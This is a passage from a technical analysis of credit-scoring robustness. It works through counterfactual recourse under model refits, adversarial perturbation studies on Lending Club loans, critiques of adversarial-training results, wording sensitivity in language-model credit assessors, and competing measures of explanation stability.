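An applicant may take months to follow the advice in a counterfactual explanation, and the lender may refit its model in the meantime. Suppose the lender advises the applicant to cut her utilisation from 0.45 to 0.43. If a refit raises the weight on utilisation from 3 to 3.1 and changes nothing else, her log-odds at 0.43 are −1.367 and the lender refuses her again. If she had cut her utilisation to 0.42, her log-odds would be −1.398 and she would get the loan.

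Advice is safer if it leads to approval for all new weights within a set range. Another method is to assign probabilities to the new weights and require that the advice lead to approval with, say, 95 per cent probability. In the table, the refitted weight on utilisation is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Advised utilisation | Amount to pay off | Highest weight it survives | Chance of approval after the refit |
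|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 0.438 | 121 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 0.43 | 200 | 3.06 | 71% |
| 0.42 | 300 | 3.13 | 90% |
| 0.41 | 400 | 3.20 | 98% |

The top row shows the smallest change that works under the current model, which is what an ordinary counterfactual search is designed to find. That change gives the applicant a 50 per cent chance of approval, and a further 179 raises it to 90 per cent.

The range method requires a larger repayment when several weights can change. If the constant can move by 0.02, the weight on utilisation by 0.1 and the weight on income by 0.0005, the worst case requires a utilisation below 0.398, and the applicant has to pay off a little over 520. That is probably too cautious, because weights don't usually all move against one applicant. A refitted logistic regression still has to match the overall default rate, so if the weight on utilisation rises by 0.1 and average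 utilisation is 0.30, the constant will tend to fall by about 0.03. Her log-odds at a utilisation of 0.43 are then −1.397, so the original advice still works.

For a neural network, the lender can carry ranges of weights through the layers in the same way as ranges of inputs. Wicker and colleagues do this for explanations, and in their tests on medical images the certificates covered changes of up to 2.5 per cent in each weight. A change from 3 to 3.1 would fall outside that range, because it is a change of 3.3 per cent. Tree ensembles have no fixed list of weights, because a refit can choose different splits, so the lender could instead refit the model on many random samples of its data and count how often the advice works. If it works in all of 300 refits, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that it would work in at least 99 per cent of refits of that kind.

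Both approaches leave out changes the lender makes on purpose. If it lowers the cut-off from 20 to 19 per cent, the applicant needs a utilisation below 0.417, so even following the advice to reach 0.42 isn't enough. A lender can guard against this more simply by promising to honour its advice for six months. The applicant then doesn't have to pay off anything extra, and the lender bears the cost of approving a few people its new model would refuse.

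### Advice that survives bad luck

The applicant's circumstances may change too, or the lender may have recorded them slightly wrongly. Robust recourse is advice that works for any applicant whose details are within a stated distance of the recorded ones. In a linear model, the extra change she must make to a field equals the most that the errors can move the score, divided by that field's weight. With possible errors of 0.01 in utilisation and 1,000 in income, she must cut utilisation by an extra 0.04 / 3 = 0.013, which means paying off about 254 instead of 121.

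*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) distinguishes between the fields a person is advised to change and those she is advised to leave alone. If the applicant reaches a utilisation of 0.43 and an unexpected bill takes her back to 0.44, she can pay off another 100. A setback in a field she was supposed to leave alone can cost her far more. After one late payment, she needs a utilisation below 0.271, which requires paying off nearly 1,600 more. After three late payments, the lender would refuse her even if she owed nothing on her cards.

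Virgolin and Fracaros look for advice that setbacks are unlikely to disrupt, and also for advice that people can still follow with little extra effort after a setback. In their experiments on five datasets, ordinary counterfactuals were often fragile. Even random setbacks could make the advice take much more effort to follow, or make it impossible. Searching for robust advice from the start greatly reduced the effort needed to recover. Making advice robust to setbacks was also easier and faster for the fields people were supposed to change than for those they were supposed to leave alone.

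The method checks a sample of possible setbacks because, for an arbitrary model, testing one point proves nothing about any other. If the model has monotonicity constraints, running it once on the worst combination of setbacks is enough.

### Length, causes and reason codes

A proven explanation can be far too long for a notice. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares methods on a random forest trained on Australian credit data. Sufficient reasons from a solver had 38 conditions on average. A condition is a single test from a tree, such as whether income is above a certain value, so several can concern the same field. Explanations from Anchors, which finds nearly sufficient reasons by sampling, had only 2.5 conditions. They applied to 22 per cent of cases, against 9 per cent for the solver's, and predicted the model's decision correctly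 99 per cent of the time. For a notice with room for four reasons, the shorter explanations seem worth the small loss of accuracy, as long as the lender doesn't call them guaranteed.

Sufficient reasons also tend to be longest for applicants near the cut-off, whose decisions and reasons are already the least stable. When the margin is small, a change in almost any field that could still improve might reverse the refusal, so the solver has to keep that field in the reason.

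The proof covers only the decision, not the applicant's level of risk. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason doesn't show how confident the model is across the cases the reason covers. For example, two applicants each have a utilisation of 0.45 and an income of 120,000, but one has no late payments and the other has five. The lender refuses both, at default probabilities of 20.6 per cent and 76 per cent respectively. Their utilisation and income are a sufficient reason for both refusals, although most people would mention the late payments first when explaining the second.

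A proof about the model doesn't establish what causes people to default, either. If the applicant moves 300 of her card debt to a loan that isn't included in the model's data, her utilisation falls to 0.42 and the lender approves her, but she owes as much as before. Most of these methods also treat fields as independent, which Virgolin and Fracaros acknowledge is rarely quite true. Someone who works longer hours to pay down her cards also raises her income, and may need to pay off less than advised.

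Shanklin and colleagues argue that measuring an explanation's faithfulness to the model requires deciding which alternative applications to compare, what counts as a good result in each comparison and how to combine the results. They apply this argument to a US bank's proposal for refusal notices, which picks the set of reasons with the highest average Baseline Shapley contribution. The legal setting supports some of the bank's choices but leaves others unresolved. A solver's proof can't settle these choices because it already assumes that a reason is whatever guarantees the decision.

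That answer can conflict with the methods that US lenders may use. The first applicant's sufficient reason includes her income because a higher income would have got her the loan. But under the CFPB's method of comparing her with applicants who only just passed, her income counts in her favour, so the lender shouldn't give it as a reason for refusal.

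## Experiments that perturb the inputs of credit models

To measure how much perturbations reduce a model's accuracy across a loan book, researchers alter some of the fields in thousands of past applications, rerun the model and compare its predictions with the borrowers' later repayment records. The loss of accuracy depends on which fields they alter, by how much, and whose applications they choose, so a reported figure means little without those details.

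### Four perturbations of Lending Club loans

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed test of this kind at the University of Twente. Their data cover 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors. About one borrower in five defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, adapted to tables.

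They changed only fields they thought an applicant could plausibly manipulate: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance (mostly card debt), revolving utilisation, loan purpose and zip code. This list overstates what an applicant can manipulate, because she can lower the utilisation on her credit file by paying off debt but not by misstating it.

The study uses four kinds of perturbation:

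- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each permitted numerical field by the full budget in one step, in the direction that makes a defaulter look safer.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one.
- DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the decision flips, and has no fixed budget.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum at random and swaps some categories. It imitates corrupted data.

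FGSM, PGD and DeepFool require the model's weights, which applicants don't have, so the results are a stress test rather than a forecast of what applicants would do. The table gives the AUC of each model after ordinary training.

| Test loans | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| FGSM | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.868 |
| PGD | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.868 |
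| DeepFool | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.864 |

The transformer's lowest figure, 0.856, is somewhat uncertain because the paper's appendix reports a different set of averages. In that set, the transformer scores 0.906 on unchanged loans, 0.872 under DeepFool and 0.865, its lowest, under salt-and-pepper noise.

The number of loans that each model classes as defaults gives a rough count of decision flips, which AUC doesn't measure. Out of 62,599 test loans, the logistic regression predicts 17,453 defaults before FGSM and 16,118 after it. If the lender refuses every predicted default, 1,335 refusals have turned into approvals. That is 2 per cent of all the loans, but about 14 per cent of the defaulters whom the model had correctly identified before FGSM.

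### What a budget of 0.1 means in dollars

Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled every numerical field so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, and let FGSM and PGD move each permitted field by up to 0.1. The highest income in the file is $8,706,582, so a tenth of the full range would be about $870,000. They removed implausible values before rescaling but do not state the limits they used, so readers cannot work out the true perturbation budget from the paper.

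*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more sensible estimate, using what appears to be the same file. It reports the range of each field without the lowest and highest 1 per cent of values.

| Field | Median | A tenth of the middle 98 per cent | A tenth of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $64,000 | $23,100 | $870,658 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 16.9 | 3.5 points | 1,000 points |
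| Revolving balance | $11,181 | $8,334 | $174,327 |
| Revolving utilisation | 54.8% | 9.7 points | 89 points |

Even the smaller budget allows changes much larger than rounding, since a borrower with the median income would have to report $87,100 to use all of it. In the logistic model from the worked example, changing utilisation by ten points and income by $23,100 shifts the log-odds by 0.53 in total. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, that is enough to get approval for anyone whose true probability of default is below about 30 per cent.

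Scaling by the full range also makes the allowed change in every borrower's income depend on the highest income in the data.

Smaller budgets can still reduce a model's performance if the attack changes more fields. While choosing the budget, Niewzwaag and colleagues let FGSM change every field. The AUC fell from 0.86 with a budget of 0.02 to 0.78 with 0.1 and 0.57 with 0.2. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, it was 0.36, which is worse than random guessing.

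### A zip code that may reveal the outcome

An AUC of 0.90 is suspiciously high for consumer loans. AlMarri and colleagues removed the address before fitting a boosted-tree model, which reached only 0.73. Nortey, Asante-Koranteng and colleagues got 0.80 from their best ensemble on Lending Club data, and found that utilisation, income and the debt-to-income ratio mattered most (*An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction*, 2026). Niewzwaag and colleagues used the zip code as an input.

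The addresses in this file seem to be invented. *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024), a data-analysis exercise, shows a few rows of what looks like the same data. Two of the four visible addresses have the zip code 05113, but one is in South Dakota and the other in West Virginia. Even if the states matched, two of four borrowers would be very unlikely to share a zip code, because the United States has tens of thousands of them. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, part of an online course, uses a Lending Club file that it describes as "a special version" and warns students that the original won't work.

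If whoever invented the addresses gave different zip codes to borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted, the zip code would reveal the outcome. This is an inference, because none of these sources gives default rates by zip code. Anyone with the file could check it by tabulating those rates or by refitting the models without zip codes.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their tests on loans from Prosper, another US peer-to-peer lender, with the borrower's state in place of the zip code, and the results fit the same explanation. The AUCs on unchanged Prosper loans were only 0.70 to 0.71. Salt-and-pepper noise, which can swap zip codes in the Lending Club data and states in the Prosper data, lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.05 on Lending Club but by less than 0.01 on Prosper, as one would expect if the zip codes revealed the loans' outcomes and the states did not. The two datasets also differ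 in other ways, including size, so this is only supporting evidence.

If the zip code leaks the outcome, the Lending Club results understate the danger from manipulation. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool appear to have changed only the four numerical fields, so the models could still rely on the zip code. On Prosper, the neural network's score fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, which is not far above guessing.

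### Adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed cases so that it resists similar perturbations. In the standard form, they look for the weights w that minimise

average over borrowers of [ max over δ in S of loss( f_w(x + δ), y ) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, and y is what the borrower actually did. The inner step finds the change δ that most increases the current model's error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Developers repeat both steps many times, recomputing the perturbations as the weights change.

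For a logistic regression, the inner step has an exact answer. Let y be +1 for a borrower who defaults and −1 for one who repays, and let z be the log-odds of default. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)). The worst perturbation shifts the log-odds in the wrong direction by the same total as in the linear certificate, so the loss becomes

ln( 1 + e^( −yz + |w₁|ε₁ + … + |wₙ|εₙ ) )

where εᵢ is zero for any field that cannot move. Developers can make the extra term smaller only by shrinking the weights on fields that can move.

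This also explains why adversarial training can make a model worse at distinguishing between honest applicants. Suppose it reduces the weight on utilisation in the worked example from 3 to 2. A false reduction of ten points in utilisation then lowers the log-odds by 0.20 instead of 0.30. But the difference in log-odds between honest applicants with utilisations of 0.10 and 0.70 also falls, from 1.8 to 1.2, even though utilisation predicts default. Training also takes longer, because Baviskar uses ten gradient steps to construct each perturbation and has to repeat them throughout training.

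### Why the trained models beat their own clean scores

Niewzwaag and colleagues used a simpler version, in which 80 per cent of the training data were unchanged loans and 20 per cent were perturbed ones. After training with FGSM perturbations, the transformer performed better on loans perturbed by FGSM than on unchanged loans, with an AUC of 0.980 compared with 0.901. It identified 94 per cent of the defaulters among the perturbed loans and 68 per cent among the unchanged ones.

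This perturbation helps the lender catch defaulters, so a defaulter who understood the model would leave her application unchanged. Because making no change is always an option, worst-case performance can never be better than the clean score. The 0.980 therefore cannot be the model's worst-case performance.

Niewzwaag and colleagues' explanation is that FGSM and PGD shift the permitted fields by a fixed amount, and that the trained model learns to recognise this shift, which makes perturbed defaulters easier to identify. This works only if the perturbation is more common among defaulters, which they do not point out, and their figures suggest that they perturbed only defaulters. The ordinary transformer correctly accepts 84.0 per cent of good loans both before perturbation and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. If the researchers had also made good borrowers look safer, that share should have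 risen. The perturbation itself therefore seems to have revealed the outcome. A model could learn that an unusually high income combined with low utilisation indicates default, because defaulters in the altered data often had that combination.

The logistic regression allows a stricter check, because in a linear model an attack based on the model's own weights moves every defaulter towards approval. The share of defaulters caught can then only fall or stay the same. After training on FGSM, however, this share rose from 71.0 per cent on unchanged loans to 86.8 per cent on perturbed ones, so the test perturbations can't have come from the FGSM-trained model's own weights. They probably came from the ordinary model's weights. If so, at least one of the four numerical fields must now have the opposite effect on the prediction; a higher income, for example, might raise the predicted risk. That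 reversal would harm honest applicants, and a manipulator who knew about it could exploit it.

Standard adversarial training guards against this because developers recompute the attack as the model learns. Once the model starts treating a high income as a sign of default, the next round of perturbations lowers incomes instead.

Salt-and-pepper noise is a useful comparison because it affects good and bad loans alike. Training on it raised the transformer's AUC under the same noise from 0.864 to 0.879, still below its AUC of 0.904 on clean data. The improvement is believable and much smaller than the one for FGSM. Training on FGSM or PGD did not protect against the noise.

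The effect of FGSM training on unchanged loans is also hard to judge from accuracy alone. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0.824 to 0.846, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9 to 68.4 per cent. In each test set, it missed about 930 more defaulters and accepted about 2,300 more good loans. Most of this change is equivalent to using a more lenient cut-off. AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, fell by only 0.004.

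Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of perturbations when a lender doesn't know which kind to expect. A transformer trained this way had an AUC of 0.903 on unchanged loans, 0.979 under FGSM and 0.875 under salt-and-pepper noise. The recommendation is reasonable, but the AUC of 0.979 has the same flaw as the 0.980.

Niewzwaag and colleagues cite two related papers from 2025. Schwab and Kriebel studied how to protect transformer models for credit scoring, and Straus and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Twente study, proposed a defence based on SHAP. Niewzwaag and colleagues classify neither paper as testing several kinds of attack, so their contribution is mainly the comparison across attacks.

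### Perturbed applications that could exist

Perturbing fields independently can produce impossible applications, which a lender could reject with a simple consistency check. Ghamizi and colleagues worked with a major bank in 2020 to test a credit scoring system under constraints that rule out such applications. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that this work also showed that perturbations have to be inconspicuous where staff check applications by hand.

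Simonetto and colleagues developed a test that perturbs applications while keeping them consistent. It leaves unchangeable fields alone, keeps the others within their bounds, and recalculates any field that depends on others. A fast gradient-based search first looks for a change that flips the model's decision. If it finds none, a slower evolutionary search tries many combinations of changes and keeps the best. They applied the test to five types of neural network on four datasets, including one of Lending Club loans.

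On those loans, two earlier gradient attacks had almost no effect, and one of them did not flip a single decision in any of the five networks. A lender that had run only that attack would have concluded that its model was completely robust. The new test used a better search on the same networks, and in four of the five it reduced the share of bad loans classed correctly from between 66 and 70 per cent to below 8 per cent.

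However, the allowed changes were large. An input could move a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a single field could change by half its range. The results show that these networks can fail badly, but not that typing errors would make them fail.

Simonetto and colleagues then applied standard adversarial training. The figures are the percentage of bad loans that each network classes correctly.

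| Network | Ordinary, unchanged | Ordinary, attacked | Trained, unchanged | Trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of these figures rises under attack, unlike the Twente figures, and none should in a genuine worst-case test. TabTransformer and RLN became far more robust with no visible drawback, while VIME improved only slightly. STG had been the most robust network before training and was nearly useless after it, and TabNet no longer identified any bad loans.

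The table leaves out good borrowers. A network that rejected every applicant would score 100 in every column, so some of the gains may come from stricter decisions. A lender would also need to know how many good applicants each trained network rejects.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) extended this work into a public benchmark of more than 200 models in five settings from finance, healthcare and security. It tests seven defences adapted from image recognition, with and without extra synthetic training data. A shared benchmark makes it harder for developers to choose a weak attack that their own model withstands.

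### Smaller changes to more fields

Baviskar's December 2025 study uses a much smaller budget, 0.05 standard deviations per field, which would be about $3,100 of income on the Lending Club data. Yet PGD lowered the AUC of his neural network from 0.735 to 0.658, a bigger fall than in the Twente study's main results. The AUC was about 0.71 with a budget of 0.01 and about 0.56 with a budget of 0.10.

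Part of the reason may be that the attack can change more fields. Baviskar also attacks every borrower's prediction, making defaulters look safer and good borrowers look riskier. No applicant would want to look riskier, so AUC falls more than it would if applicants acted in their own interest with the same budget.

Baviskar also reports that the attack raises the lender's expected loss by about 5 per cent, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. Expected loss here is the probability of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount owed. If the probability comes from the model, as it appears to, the attack has changed only the lender's estimate, because altering the records of past borrowers doesn't make any more of them default. To measure actual losses, Baviskar would have had to count the bad loans that the lender approved because of the perturbations.

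Adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.735 to 0.743 on unchanged data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. The attack lowered the AUC by 0.077 both before and after this training. Training also brought the predicted probabilities closer to actual default rates, and under attack the average gap between the two fell from 0.081 to about 0.03.

This evidence is weak on its own. Baviskar does not name the credit dataset, and one of the references has a placeholder instead of an identifier. None of the three studies tests a tree ensemble. The output of a tree is constant between splits, so gradients don't help in attacking it, and an attack has to use a search or a solver.

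### When robustness pays for itself

A lender may reasonably decide that a robust model is not worth building. Let a be the share of applications that people manipulate, b the average amount that a robust model saves on each of these, and c the average amount that its poorer predictions cost on each honest application. The robust model pays for itself only if

a × b > (1 − a) × c, or equivalently a > c / (b + c)

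Suppose a lender earns 1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on each default. It breaks even at a default probability of 20 per cent and uses that as its cut-off. The large perturbation described earlier can win approval for applicants whose default probability is between 20 and 30 per cent. The lender loses an average of 0.3 × 4,000 − 0.7 × 1,000 = 500 on an applicant at 30 per cent and nothing on one at 20 per cent, so a typical loss is 250. If one manipulated application in five would lead to such a mistake and a robust model would prevent them all, b is 50. If the robust model's poorer predictions cost 5 per honest application, the model is worthwhile only when more than 9 per cent of applicants manipulate their applications.

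The table of five networks gives a similar estimate. Adversarial training made VIME misclassify about 1.5 more of every 100 unaltered bad loans and correctly classify about 8.0 more of every 100 attacked ones. If all mistakes on bad loans cost the same, the training is worthwhile only if applicants manipulate more than 1.5 / (1.5 + 8.0), or 16 per cent, of the bad loans. TabTransformer and RLN have no such threshold because training improved their results on both unaltered and attacked loans, although any harm to good borrowers would create one.

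Real applicants are also much less capable than these attacks assume, because they can't see the model's weights and some changes take money or effort. Simonetto and colleagues cite a proposal by Kireev and colleagues to account for the cost and benefit of changing each field. A lender can make income harder to misstate by asking for a payslip, which may be cheaper than retraining the model and doesn't worsen its predictions.

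The main reply is that honest errors, such as out-of-date balances and mistyped incomes, occur without an attacker. The share of applications that contain an error could be far above 9 or 16 per cent.

Honest errors in the data are a good reason to care about robustness, but not necessarily to use adversarial training. They aren't chosen to do the most damage, and in the Twente study, training on FGSM or PGD didn't improve robustness to random corruption. Training on random corruption helped a little and lowered the clean AUC by no more than 0.003. Salt-and-pepper noise is still a crude imitation of clerical error, because it can replace an income with the highest one on file, which clerks rarely do. A lender would do better to train and test on errors like those it finds when it corrects its own records.

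The break-even calculation also counts only the lender's money. The applicant in the worked example has a 20.6 per cent probability of default, so approving her by mistake would cost this lender an average of 30. Near the cut-off, a flip in either direction costs the lender almost nothing, but it determines whether the applicant gets the loan. A lender that considers only its own profit will therefore spend very little on preventing these flips.

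### Language models and the wording of an application

When a lender uses a language model to assess applications, the wording and order of the fields can also change the decision. A scorecard receives numbers in fixed positions, so its result is the same whether the form says "annual income" or "yearly earnings", and whichever field comes first. A language model receives the field names and their order as part of its input. If rewording an application changes the decision, the change is unjustified because the facts about the applicant are the same.

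Wording is likely to matter most when the lender has not trained the model on past loans, because the model has not learned how each field relates to default at that lender and has to rely on what the field names mean. AlMarri and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024 without such training. They gave each model the names and values of 21 fields and asked for the probability of repayment. The models' AUCs were 0.61, 0.65 and 0.67, against 0.73 for the boosted trees.

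Labels clearly affected the language models' predictions. Lending Club gives each loan a grade from A to G and a finer sub-grade from A1 to G5. The boosted trees relied mainly on the sub-grade, but all three language models relied more on the plain grade. In the best of them, Gemma, the grade's average SHAP contribution was 0.079, compared with 0.013 in the boosted trees. If a lender numbered its grades from 1 to 7 instead, it could refit the trees without loss, but the language model could get the order backwards, since 1 could mean either the best grade or the worst.

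When AlMarri and colleagues asked Gemma how the debt-to-income ratio affects repayment, its answer was "negative". But in its assessments of individual loans, high ratios tended to raise its estimate of the chance of repayment. A lender that relied on the first answer to explain a refusal could give the wrong reason.

These results suggest that wording matters, but they don't show how many decisions a change in wording would flip. AlMarri and colleagues did not vary the wording or order of their prompt templates. The models they tested are also far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may respond differently.

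A lender can run the missing test itself by writing each of several hundred past applications in ten ways, with the fields in different orders and under different names, and counting the applicants who don't get the same decision every time. It should also submit one version ten times unchanged, because language models often choose their words partly at random, and the lender might otherwise attribute random changes in the decision to the wording.

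## Experiments on the stability of explanations

When a lender's explanation software gives different reasons for the same refusal, there are four possible causes. One of the applicant's inputs may have changed slightly, or the software may have used different random numbers. Someone may have changed the background data, the past applications from which SHAP fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. Or the lender may have refitted its model. Cleaner records address the first cause, more computing time the second, a written policy on background data the third, and a check of the explanations at every refit the fourth. If an experiment lets several causes vary at once, the lender can't tell which remedy is needed.

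### Putting a number on the change

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score called the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability, or CIES. It works like this:

1. Explain the applicant's case and rank the inputs by the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign.
2. Give the input ranked r a weight of 1/r, then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
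3. Make 20 copies of the application, add random noise to the numerical fields (usually 3 per cent of each value), and explain every copy.
4. Divide the average weighted change in the contributions by the weighted size of the original explanation, and subtract the result from 1. If this gives a negative number, the score is zero.

CIES = max( 0, 1 − average of Σ wᵢ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)| / Σ wᵢ |φᵢ(x)| )

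The applicant in the worked example has contributions of 0.45 for utilisation, 0.43 for income and −0.20 for late payments. The respective weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the weighted size of her explanation is 0.245 + 0.117 + 0.036 = 0.399. In a single copy with a utilisation of 0.44, the contribution of utilisation falls to 0.42 and the others stay the same. The weighted change is 6/11 × 0.03 = 0.016, so CIES is 1 − 0.016 / 0.399 = 0.96.

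That score is close to perfect, yet the top reason has changed from utilisation to income. With 3 per cent noise in both fields, her expected CIES is about 0.94, and income comes first in about 36 per cent of the copies. Văduva and colleagues introduce the index out of concern that a small change in the data might replace the most important reason, but CIES only measures how far each contribution moves and doesn't take the new ranking into account.

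Other measures treat the same change very differently. The Lipschitz score takes the largest ratio, L, of the change in the explanation to the change in the inputs, and converts it to 1 / (1 + L). Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, turn each explanation into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. If p and q are the two sets of shares and m is their average, the divergence is

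JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

and the robustness score is 1 minus its average over the noisy copies. Kendall's tau and Jaccard similarity use only the ranking. The table applies all five measures to the move from 0.45 to 0.44.

| Measure | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon robustness | 1 − JSD | 0.9998 |
| CIES | As above | 0.96 |
| Lipschitz score | 1 / (1 + L), inputs in standard deviations | 0.63 |
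| Kendall's tau | (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs | 0.33 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top reason | Reasons in both lists / reasons in either list | 0 |

Calling an explanation "98 per cent stable" therefore means little without naming the measure. The Lipschitz score also depends on the units, and drops to 0.25 when utilisation is measured as a fraction instead of in standard deviations. The Jensen–Shannon score requires non-negative shares, so it discards the signs and would not change if an input went from raising the risk to lowering it by the same amount.

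For refusal notices, the measures based on ranking come closest to what the applicant sees. But they count a swap between two nearly equal reasons as heavily as a swap between a large reason and a trivial one.

### Noise in the inputs

Văduva and colleagues tested four kinds of tree ensemble on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank clients with 20 fields. They explained each model's predictions for 100 test applicants. For SHAP, they used a method that calculates exact values for trees and kept the model fixed, so only the noise in the inputs varied.

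| Model | CIES with SHAP | CIES with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.713 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.654 |

The last three are widely used programs for gradient boosting. The LIME column also reflects LIME's own random sampling. Running LIME repeatedly without adding noise to the inputs would show how much of the drop comes from this sampling.

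The SHAP column probably overstates how stable the explanations are. The test adds no noise to categorical fields, which make up 13 of the 20 fields in German Credit, so it leaves out errors such as a clerk ticking the wrong box for employment status. The published procedure also rescales the data before adding noise in proportion to each value. If the rescaling sets the average of each field to zero, as the most common method does, an applicant with an average income gets almost no noise in that field.

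Stable predictions didn't guarantee stable explanations. Across applicants, the rank correlation between prediction stability and explanation stability was 0.72 for random forests, but only 0.33 to 0.44 for the boosted models. In many cases the contributions behind a prediction changed while the prediction itself hardly moved.

SHAP contributions must add up to the model's output minus a constant, so when the output changes a lot, some of the contributions must change too. The failed perturbation test in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* is therefore relevant here, although it concerns predictions and not explanations. The study combined four boosted models and a neural network into one credit model and perturbed its inputs at a strength of 0.01. The predicted probability changed by 7.8 percentage points on average and by 32.8 at most, against the study's own limit of 5. With changes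 this large, the model's explanations can't be very stable either.

### Why CIES and Lipschitz scores disagree about boosted trees

Averaged over German Credit and two business datasets, the two measures agree about random forests and disagree badly about boosting.

| Model | CIES | CIES without rank weights | Lipschitz score, worst copy | Lipschitz score, average copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.921 |
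| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.307 | 0.494 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.144 | 0.280 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.159 | 0.291 |

Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to one or two unimportant inputs whose contributions are volatile in boosted models. These inputs dominate the Lipschitz score, which is based on the worst case and treats all inputs alike, but CIES gives them little weight. The paper's figures suggest that this explains only a small part of the gap. Without the rank weights, the boosted models still score 0.77 to 0.89 on CIES. Using the average copy instead of the worst one raises their Lipschitz scores, but only to between 0.28 and 0.49.

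Most of the gap seems to come from what each measure divides by. CIES divides the change in the explanation by the size of the explanation, whereas the Lipschitz score divides it by the size of the change in the inputs. Suppose a boosted model gives an applicant contributions of 1.0 for late payments, 0.5 for income and −0.2 for utilisation, and she is just below a split that would raise the utilisation contribution to +0.2. Two of her 20 copies cross the split, and the nearer one is 0.05 standard deviations away from her. The average change is small compared with the explanation, so CIES is 0.99, or 0.98 without the rank weights. But the largest ratio of explanation change to input change is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, which gives a Lipschitz score of 0.11. If that copy had been half as far away and still crossed the split, the ratio would have been 16 and CIES would have been the same.

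Units may account for some of the rest. By default, the standard SHAP software for trees explains a random forest's probability but a boosted model's log-odds, and a given change in probability is at least four times as large in log-odds. The units cancel in CIES but not in the Lipschitz score, so if Văduva and colleagues kept the defaults, their Lipschitz comparison was biased against the boosted models. Units can't explain all of it, however, because the scores for random forest and XGBoost correspond to ratios of about 0.2 and 5.3.

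CIES suits a lender worried about ordinary errors better than the Lipschitz score does, because most errors don't cross a split. The Lipschitz score is more useful for finding applicants who are right next to a split. As a compromise, *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the inputs, the model's internal workings or the model's output. It tested seven explanation methods on three datasets, including German Credit, with 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 cases. The measures based on the model's workings and output reflected the model's stability better than the measure based on its inputs.

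Văduva and colleagues also argue that rank weighting distinguishes models better, because CIES differed significantly from the unweighted version in all 24 of their comparisons. This shows only that the two versions give different numbers. The gap between the most and least stable models in the table is 0.08 with the weights and 0.13 without them, so the unweighted version separates the models more.

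### Random numbers inside the explainer

Exact SHAP values require the model's output for every subset of the inputs. Fast exact methods exist for trees, but for other models the software usually samples some of the subsets. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this sampling by explaining the same applicants five times with the same model and comparing all ten pairs of runs.

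Their default set-up also drew new background data for each run, so differences between runs could come from either the background data or the sampling of subsets. One of their extra tests separated the two causes, using a version of German Credit with 16 fields. These have 65,536 subsets, of which the software sampled up to 1,024. When they used all 790 training records as the background, only the sampling could differ between runs. The three largest contributions still came from a different set of inputs in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of the pairs of runs for two kinds of neural network. On a medical dataset with eight fields, where the software could run all 256 subsets, the figure was zero to the nearest per cent.

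LIME has the same problem in a different form, and Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, devised two indices for it. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes what they check. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) concerns whether repeated runs select the same inputs, and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) whether an input gets the same coefficient each time. For runs that each select k inputs, the first amounts to

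VSI = average over pairs of runs of (inputs selected in both runs / k)

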